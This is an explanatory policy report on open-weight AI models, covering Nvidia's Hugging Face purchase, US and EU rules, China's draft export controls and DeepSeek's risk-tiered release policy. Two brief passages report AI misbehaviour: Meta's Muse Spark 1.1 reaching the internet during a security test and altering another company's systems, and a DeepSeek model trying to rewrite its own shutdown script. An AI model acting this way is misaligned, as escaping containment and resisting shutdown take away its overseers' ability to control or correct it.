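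Whoever hosts a model will probably buy chips from Nvidia, which has the largest share of the AI chip market. Nvidia may soon also own Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. On 3 September, Huang (2026) announced the plan to buy it for about $12.93 billion in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He said that the site had more than 18 million users and over 3 million models, and promised that it would stay open to every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. Delangue had also called the concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI".

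Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not gone through. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report, says that the Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the site against its rivals. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approved it.

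In December 2025 Nvidia also bought SchedMD, which develops Slurm, a program that shares out work on supercomputers. Some specialists worried about losing access to it. But Slurm is under the GPL, so if Nvidia neglected it or closed later versions, other programmers could continue from the last free one. Anyone can likewise copy a model from Hugging Face to another site, but it would be harder to attract Hugging Face's 18 million users or gain its owner's power to decide which models people find first. Nvidia has made promises about both, but no licence obliges it to keep them.

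### Why developers may stop publishing

Meta's Llama models were for several years the leading American example of open weights. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue. He also wanted to avoid building Meta's products on a competitor's closed technology. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced, and in April 2026 it launched its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights. Meta has since released other open models, including one small enough for a personal device. But in August an opinion article in Fortune (2026) complained that no American lab was regularly publishing open models of the highest class.

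Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but in September 2025 it kept Qwen3-Max, its largest at the time, for its own hosted service. This makes commercial sense because free models attract developers, some of whom will later pay for a better one. Open-weight companies can also sell hosting, customised models and agents that carry out tasks inside a business. Stanford HAI's brief on Chinese developers says it is still uncertain whether such strategies can last.

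DeepSeek's accounts suggest that the difficulty is paying to develop the next model. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with state support while charging prices that American competitors struggle to match. DeepSeek did lose 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, on revenue of 475 million yuan (about $71 million). Yet its hosted service had a gross margin of nearly 83%, so customers paid far more than the direct cost of answering their requests. Low prices for existing models could therefore continue without subsidy. But gross margin normally excludes research costs, and a developer that gives away its weights competes for hosting income with everyone else who offers the model.

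The GPL would not have prevented any of these decisions. It binds people who pass on somebody else's code, but it has never obliged an author to publish the next version. Users of a GPL program are protected mainly because they have the source code and can keep developing it without the author. The author also needs outside contributors' consent to release a closed version that contains their code.

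Open models have weaker protection on both counts. A developer can train its next model from scratch without using any outsider's improvements, so it doesn't need anyone's consent to keep the new weights private. Users keep the old weights, but they need a great deal of computing power to develop them into a competitive new model.

Cursor has shown that a well-funded company can do this. It built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on Kimi K2.5, which it had also used for Composer 2, and 85% of the computing for the new model went to Cursor's own additional training. Cursor did not have to share the result. The outsider that had gone furthest in developing an open model then became part of a large AI company in August, when SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned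 Cursor*.

### Dependence on Chinese developers

A company that uses Kimi or Qwen to avoid depending on OpenAI may come to depend on China instead. The House committees compare this with Huawei and ZTE, whose telephone equipment American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, even after Congress's intelligence committee warned about it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The committees also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, likewise thinks China is giving the weights away so that it can sell the technology around them and control the resulting dependency.

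The comparison with Huawei is limited because a telephone network relies on its supplier for parts and updates, whereas a downloaded model runs without any contact with its developer. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that China's National Intelligence Law can require Chinese developers to assist the state. This is a serious concern for anyone sending data to DeepSeek's own service. But as Isshiki explains, if an American company runs the model on American servers, data does not go to China just because the model came from there.

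The remaining security worry is that a developer could train something harmful into a model before publishing it. The committees warn that ordinary tests may not detect this. Uren finds this warning vague because any AI system may have faults that are hard to detect. That is true, but if a government can compel a developer to cooperate, there is reason to look for deliberate faults as well as accidental ones.

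Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that businesses will always ignore security to save money (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash, at least, seems to be an exception, as it told the committees that it treats all of the model's output as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the model's files.

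Replacing a model is also easier than replacing radio equipment on thousands of towers. Lindy, a company that automates office work, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and could presumably move it back. Cursor told the committees that it would look into phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". The committees reply that developers can rename a model and build it into other products until nobody knows where it came from, and that replacing it can take months. That would be expensive, but still faster than the years carriers needed to replace their equipment.

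China's influence therefore depends mainly on models its developers have not yet published. Moonshot has already made its terms stricter, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. If the releases stopped, American companies would keep their existing copies, but these would gradually fall behind, and the companies would be left with closed American models or weaker open ones. In response, the committees mainly propose a national programme to build American open-weight models.

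A company in Germany or India faces a different risk. If it relies on Claude, the American government can cut off its access overnight, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. If it has downloaded Kimi K3, it can keep using that version even if Beijing denies it the next one.

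## What limits on open models have the United States and Europe adopted or proposed?

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union bans developers from publishing a model's weights or companies from downloading them. Current American rules mainly restrict what the federal government and its contractors may use. European law puts duties on developers but lifts some of them for open models, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Members of Congress have formally proposed further limits, and newspapers have reported that officials were considering tougher measures.

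### Decisions before 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the US government not to restrict open weights for now. According to The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*, the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions and thought a ban would stop researchers and regulators from learning more. It wanted the government to keep gathering evidence of risks and benefits and be ready to limit access to the weights of later models if necessary.

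In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that such a model, or an altered version of it, did not help anyone cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The developer of an open model would therefore have had some responsibility for such harm even if someone else had removed the model's safeguards. That responsibility would have passed to the other person only if they spent more than $10 million retraining the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A milder California law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents,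 whether their models' weights are open or closed.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, again starting at 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover published weights, since American export controls generally don't apply to information that anyone can obtain. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because foreign buyers could download something better. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

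### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

By late July 2026 Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open Chinese model that competed with the best closed American models at programming. On 22 July the director of the White House science office publicly accused the company of misconduct. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's summary of the statement, Moonshot "may have operated a covert platform" to distil American models on a large scale, and had trained its own models on advanced hardware it was not authorised to obtain.

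American officials had made similar accusations before. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful techniques to copy from American models, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. A year later the Trump administration accused Chinese organisations of industrial-scale campaigns to steal American AI. The most specific accusation came in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint warning. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the agencies linked six companies to such campaigns: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

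The signatories of the July letter defended distillation as a normal technique. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reports that the House committees also accept it as a legitimate way to develop AI, but object when a company uses fake accounts or proxy networks, gets around access controls, or breaks the American developer's terms of service.

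The last of these objections applies most broadly, because closed developers commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their output. Even an American startup that paid for every answer under its own name could break the terms. Copyright gives the closed developer little help, so it would have to sue for breach of contract, which is difficult against a company in Beijing that used somebody else's account.

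Two bills in Congress would give the government a role in stopping people from copying closed AI models. The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed American models. On 5 August, a senator introduced a bill with almost the same purpose, which PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)* (2026) lists as before the Senate Banking Committee. Neither bill's title mentions publishing weights.

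It is hard to know how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. The House committees' November report attributes much of their apparent progress to it, but adds in the same finding that American companies have been selling them training data. Buying labelled data from an American supplier is not theft.

### Options reported in the press

After the accusation against Moonshot, some officials suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation, but none of these suggestions had become a rule by early December. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular models to banning all Chinese ones. The officials' reason was national security, though K3 then trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on hacking benchmarks.

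Officials had also considered blacklisting more Chinese companies. In June, Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had put this off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The usual blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before they sell to a listed company. Because the list restricts what a company can buy, it affects a developer's access to chips much more than Americans' access to the developer's models. Z.ai has been on the list for some time under its older name, Zhipu, and Americans can still download its GLM-5.2 model.

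Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that banning downloads of Chinese models might violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the models are freely available publications. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Chan and Daniel Remler thought it more workable for the government to discourage its suppliers from using the models and to publish its findings about their security risks. The State Department had said that the models were designed to spread Beijing's narratives and censor dissent. The Chinese embassy in London called the accusation baseless and malicious.

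The New York Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. In public, both have opposed a ban, OpenAI by signing the July letter and Anthropic through Amodei's statement, but both want mandatory testing. In June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI test the most powerful models before release, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI has both safety and commercial motives, since such a rule would favour large companies and might shut DeepSeek and Qwen out of the American market.

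The public and reported positions are therefore closer than they look. A testing law can apply the same rules to all models and still be harder on open ones, because only a closed developer can respond to a bad result by adding filters or limiting access. This gives OpenAI and Anthropic an advantage, but it also reflects what each kind of developer can control after release.

### The White House testing framework

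Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the official basis for federal testing. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for publishing a model.

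Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had lobbied against those drafts, called the change "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also said the order was meant only for models that made a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not for routine updates.

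The order doesn't mention open weights. Under its wording, the NSA could designate an open model that was good enough at hacking, but the procedure suits closed models better because their developers can easily give the government access first, then a few partners, then the public. Publishing weights makes them available to everyone at once.

The details are in a separate framework that the White House finished in August and did not publish. The only evidence that it exempts open models comes from Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, who cite three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The exemption may well exist, but no official text confirms it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review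 framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had seen the rules but open-source developers had mostly been left out, so the people who would benefit from the exemption could not check its terms.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues against exempting open models from the review. MacCarthy points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. He sees no sense in testing only the closed version when either might attack a website without being asked.

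One objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round a closed model's safeguards, by distilling the model or fine-tuning it. This reply is rather weak, because the developer of a closed model can inspect the fine-tuning it sells and close an account. But tests can also measure what a model can do once its safeguards are gone, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Those results are most useful for an open model, because they can affect the decision to release it only if they arrive before the weights are published.

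In late September Trump and several technology companies signed a second voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to monitor their models, set up an internal oversight team, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for the results (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). On 3 December the White House met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to have the internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Any of these companies that publish weights could apply the accord's controls to an open model only until they release it.

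### The DeepSeek order

The clearest American restriction in force is an order against one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, which the Secretary of Homeland Security signed on 24 July 2026 and published in the Federal Register on 20 October. It bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove those they already have, together with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

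The order also affects companies that sell to those agencies. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses must look for DeepSeek in anything they or their subcontractors have supplied or used for the government. They must report what they find within three business days and may not use DeepSeek on such contracts. The order doesn't stop contractors from using DeepSeek for other customers, and it places no duty on companies that don't work for the government.

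Several agencies and states, including the Navy, New York and Virginia, had already restricted DeepSeek. The order does not cover national security systems, because other officials are responsible for them. Agencies could ask for exceptions within 60 days of the signing, but that period ended before the public learned of the order.

The department's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's app and hosted service. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department cited the company's servers in China, the personal data users provide when they open an account, and security flaws in the iPhone app. Only one of its other reasons, that the models might contain malware or other weaknesses, applies to an agency that runs the weights on its own machines.

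The words "developed using DeepSeek implementations" plainly cover a document-search tool that runs on a DeepSeek model. It's unclear whether they also cover the Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, or another company's model trained on those answers, which would contain none of DeepSeek's weights. A contractor often couldn't tell whether a model was developed in one of these ways, because most developers on Hugging Face don't name the model they started from.

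In June 2026, the US military added Alibaba and Baidu to its own list of Chinese companies that it considers linked to China's armed forces, according to the American law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The list mainly affects the military's purchasing.

### The House report and the bills in Congress

The House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor made twelve nonbinding recommendations in their November report. The main restrictions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, would extend the DeepSeek ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and federal contract work, remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids, and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Airbnb could still use Qwen for customer service under these recommendations.

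The committees also want the government to help American developers. Mint reports that the proposed national programme would offer public computing power, shared testing facilities, and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. This access would presumably let American developers of open models distil closed ones with permission. The committees' other recommendations include tracking which models are in use, sharing information about threats, and punishing illicit distillation.

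The report also contains new evidence about hacking. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks without human help, about as well as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that the government's standards institute called it the most capable open model yet at hacking, and that anyone could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The institute's ranking compares open models only with one another, so the comparison with Mythos Preview depends on tests by one of Zhipu's competitors. If the comparison is right, open models caught up in less than the eight months CAISI estimated in the spring.

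The recommendations fit the committees' other worry, dependence on China, much better than they fit this evidence. Taking a Chinese model off government computers may protect the government's data, but it wouldn't stop a hacker from using Zhipu's model, and an American open model with the same abilities would be just as useful to the hacker.

The bill closest to the committees' programme is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, which would not ban any model. According to a release from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to promote American open models and find out what prevents people from using them. The department would also have to assess leading models from adversary countries for data security, censorship and help with weapons, and publish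 comparisons with American models.

Evans, a Republican from Colorado, introduced the bill on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it five days later. It then needed approval from the full Energy and Commerce Committee, the House and the Senate. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee. In *GT Voice: Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, China's state-run Global Times accused the bill's supporters of double standards for promoting openness while publicising only the risks of foreign models.

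The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would base its requirements on what a model can do. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. The wider package that includes the Act would also suspend for three years state laws on how companies build models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Jay Obernolte, who leads the effort, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

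All of these bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats won control of both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Republican sponsors will need Democratic support to try again. Limits on government purchases seem the most likely to survive, since they already have backers in both parties. The No Adversarial AI Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced together in June 2025, would generally bar federal agencies from using AI from companies tied to China and other adversaries (MeriTalk, *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*).

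### The European exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2025. It covers foreign developers who offer their models in Europe, so Moonshot has to comply as well as Mistral. Article 53 gives all such developers four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
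- give information about the model to companies that build on it
- have a policy for complying with European copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties if it also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A foreign developer who qualifies also doesn't need to appoint a representative in the EU. The reasoning is that anyone can already examine a published model and its documentation, so a separate file for each customer would add little. The copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory because, according to the Act's preamble, publishing weights may reveal little about the training data.

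The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which licences qualify. A licence must let people use, change and pass on the model without paying. It may require them to credit the developer or to share the model under the same terms, so copyleft is acceptable. It cannot limit the model to research or non-commercial use, or require a separate licence once a company has a certain number of users. The guidelines allow narrow, proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, which the Open Source Definition forbids.

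MIT and Apache 2.0 therefore qualify, but Llama's licence does not, because of its user limit. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail too, because it sets separate terms for large hosts. Kimi K2.5's is harder to classify because its display rule for large companies could count as a form of credit. A licence like BLOOM's might qualify if each forbidden use posed a serious enough risk.

Under the guidelines, someone who alters a model also becomes responsible for the new version if the alteration took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. An archive that fine-tunes a model to translate testimony uses far less than that. Cursor used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as had gone into the Kimi model it was built on, so in Europe it would count as the developer of a new model.

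### Why the exemption ends for the most powerful models

The exemption doesn't apply to a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning one whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The developer of such a model must meet all four ordinary duties. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or tampering.

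Openness makes a model easier to inspect, which is a reason to require less paperwork, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The Act's preamble adds that developers may find it harder to take corrective measures after an open release, so it stresses advance notice of such models. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will do so.

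A common rule of thumb for estimating the computing is to multiply the number of weights in use for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of the computation that the European law sets as its threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest version of Llama 3.1, nearly four times the threshold, yet V3 beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. The threshold can therefore miss a more capable model while covering a less capable one, which is close to Newsom's objection to SB 1047. The European law partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer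 above it to argue that its model doesn't pose that risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including V3 and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

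The main amendments of 2026 concern how people use AI. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission's proposal for these changes did not alter the 10²⁵ threshold or the exemption for open models. A high-risk system must meet the same requirements whether the model inside it is open or closed.

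The table groups the main American and European measures by what triggers them.

| Target | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | DeepSeek order | In force | Bars DeepSeek from civilian federal systems and contract work |
| Origin | House report's purchasing bans | Recommendation | Would extend this to all Chinese-developed models |
| Origin | Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Bill, passed by a subcommittee | Would promote American open models and publish the risks of foreign ones |
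| Origin | Bans on named Chinese models | Reported option | Unknown |
| Capability | White House testing framework | In operation, voluntary and unpublished | Reportedly exempts them |
| Capability | FRONTIER Act | Bill | Would put duties on developers of the most capable models |
| Capability | AI Act's rules on systemic risk | In force | End the exemption, normally above 10²⁵ operations |
| Use | AI Act's rules on high-risk systems | Mostly postponed | Same duties as for closed models |
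| Origin and use | House report's critical infrastructure proposal | Recommendation | Would remove Chinese models from sensitive functions |
| User | Executive Order 14409, section 4 | In force | Tells prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI for hacking |
| User | House and Senate bills on distillation | Bills | Aimed at foreign adversaries who copy closed American models |

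## Why are Chinese authorities and developers limiting open releases?

Chinese laboratories make most of the strongest open-weight models, so a decision in China to stop publishing them would affect users everywhere, probably more than any rule the United States or the European Union has adopted so far. In June 2026 Remler counted at least seven Chinese developers of capable open-weight systems. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls that cover model weights, and in December DeepSeek set conditions for publishing its own weights, but neither step has ended open releases.

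### Openness and control

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Webster, a Stanford researcher, points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi's next point was about security and control, and that he ended by asking for better protection against losing control of AI. Some listeners took Xi's call for open-source as a promise that Chinese models would stay open, but Webster concluded that the government wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

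Officials could have stopped the release of K3 but didn't. Open models had brought Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad, and put pressure on expensive American rivals. Webster doubts that the government feared dissidents would use them, since running the best models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to use closely monitored platforms. Officials may also have expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in American models, which were about six months ahead. Webster thinks they would intervene only if they saw a risk that outweighed these benefits and couldn't be reduced in other ways.

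### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published Announcement 48, a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited at all, but may export those listed as restricted with a licence. To get a licence, a company normally applies to the provincial commerce department before signing a contract, passes a technical review, and applies again after signing.

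The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and seventeen restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The prohibited technologies include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, agents for sensitive systems such as national defence, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

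A large model's core technology would be restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights)
- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it ranks among the world's top ten in a public evaluation

Kimi K3 passes the first test, with 2.8 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, found only three other Chinese models that do, two of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. No Chinese model had passed the second test by 20 October. The most any had used was roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European Union's threshold for systemic risk but a fifth of the Chinese one. The size test covers large models that use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Counting operations tends to understate the power of these models. But developers could avoid the size test by keeping their models just below 2 trillion parameters.

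The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft doesn't name an organisation whose rankings count, and the evaluation could measure overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model. A small, popular model might therefore qualify.

A model of any size would also be restricted if its developer trained it on "important data". China's internet regulator defines this broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The model could be subject to control even if the data never left China. The draft makes an exception for data that anyone can lawfully obtain. It makes another if important data is no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that the important data doesn't substantially improve research in a core technology, the developer takes security precautions and the model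 doesn't reproduce that data. A model that also met one of the other three tests would still be restricted, even if one of these exceptions applied.

These controls are only proposals, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The duty also covers deals already under way. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), companies must name the recipient and the destination, and state the technology's purpose and expected price. Unlike a licence, registration doesn't require the government's permission.

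### How the draft treats open source

The commerce ministry answered questions about open source on the same day, and IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints its answers. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open release or academic papers. A new open release of a restricted model would count as an export, but the developer would get an automatic licence and could go ahead almost as soon as it reported the release.

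| What the Chinese developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Leaves already published weights online | No control |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Serves foreign customers through a website, app or API | No control |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Ordinary licence |

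Moonshot could therefore publish its next large model worldwide more easily than it could sell a private copy to a bank in Singapore. This makes more sense if the government wants to know which foreign companies are acquiring Chinese technology than if its main aim is to prevent misuse, since the bank is much less likely to misuse the model than someone among millions of anonymous users.

The draft nevertheless alarmed people who depend on Chinese models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warned that Indian businesses could face uncertainty about future releases. The draft lists weights among the controlled technologies, and its exemption for public technology doesn't cover unpublished models. Their treatment depends on a promised licence, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on until the final rules appear.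 Even if the licence is automatic, the government will learn of each release in advance and could withhold the licence if its policy changes. It's also unclear how the promise would apply to a model that can write malicious code, because prohibited technologies can't be licensed.

Some evidence soon supported those who expected little to change. On 22 October, an account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This suggests that officials were not using registration to block open models, though they may use licences differently.

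The public consultation closed on 15 November. Ding and Anderson described the rules as a draft in an article that month, and there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. ChinaTalk notes that developers meanwhile have a reason to publish their largest models quickly, because the controls will not cover weights that are already public. Although the rules are meant partly for safety, they could therefore lead developers to rush some releases.

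### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risk. The company says it will keep publishing weights, and it has not withdrawn any model. But it must now approve each model separately for its hosted service and for download. The fullest account, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), reports that the policy came about a week after Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script.

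DeepSeek will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. In each area, it will compare the model with the strongest open-weight model at the time and with the leading closed models available through an API. It won't use an overall score, because a model that is mediocre on average may still be among the best at hacking.

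The comparison puts the model at one of three levels in each area:

- **L1:** It is weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek may publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must check it against "red lines", meaning limits on acceptable risk, and take steps to reduce the danger. It must also consider releasing the model in stages.
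- **L3:** It matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the check shows, and internal records document, a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines.

Publication at L2 and L3 also needs approval from an ethics committee of at least seven members, who may include outside experts. The staff who test a model's safety must be independent of those who manage its release.

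Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that protect its website and API. The requirement is sensible but weaker than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, because switching off the filters leaves the model's own refusals in place.

### The levels applied to an invented model

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model called Heron and scores it from 0 to 100 in each area, with higher scores meaning greater dangerous ability.

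| Area | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Heron | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological hazards | 55 | 75 | 60 | L2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 65 | 70 | 58 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 60 | 40 | L1 |

Heron's cyber score is high enough to keep its weights private unless DeepSeek can document the margin of safety. If it can't, DeepSeek could delay releasing the weights, publish another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. If DeepSeek reduced the cyber score to 70, Heron would be at L2 in two areas and could be published once it met the conditions for that level. Even if the weights stay private, DeepSeek might approve Heron for its website, where it can filter requests and close accounts.

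If a competitor then publishes an open model that scores 65 in biology, Heron drops from L2 to L1 in that area without becoming any safer. A careless developer can therefore loosen the requirements DeepSeek has to meet. Other tests of marginal risk share this weakness. The red lines are supposed to set a fixed limit, but DeepSeek has to check them only at L2 and L3.

DeepSeek also decides where those lines are. It says they rest mainly on expert judgment, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. It has not set numerical limits or said how large a margin would be sufficient. The company has promised to explain with each new model which risks it assessed and why it published, but not to release the full safety analysis. It will review the policy at least once a year and can change it. Outsiders will see that DeepSeek withheld a model, but they may not be able to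 judge whether it should have published one.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

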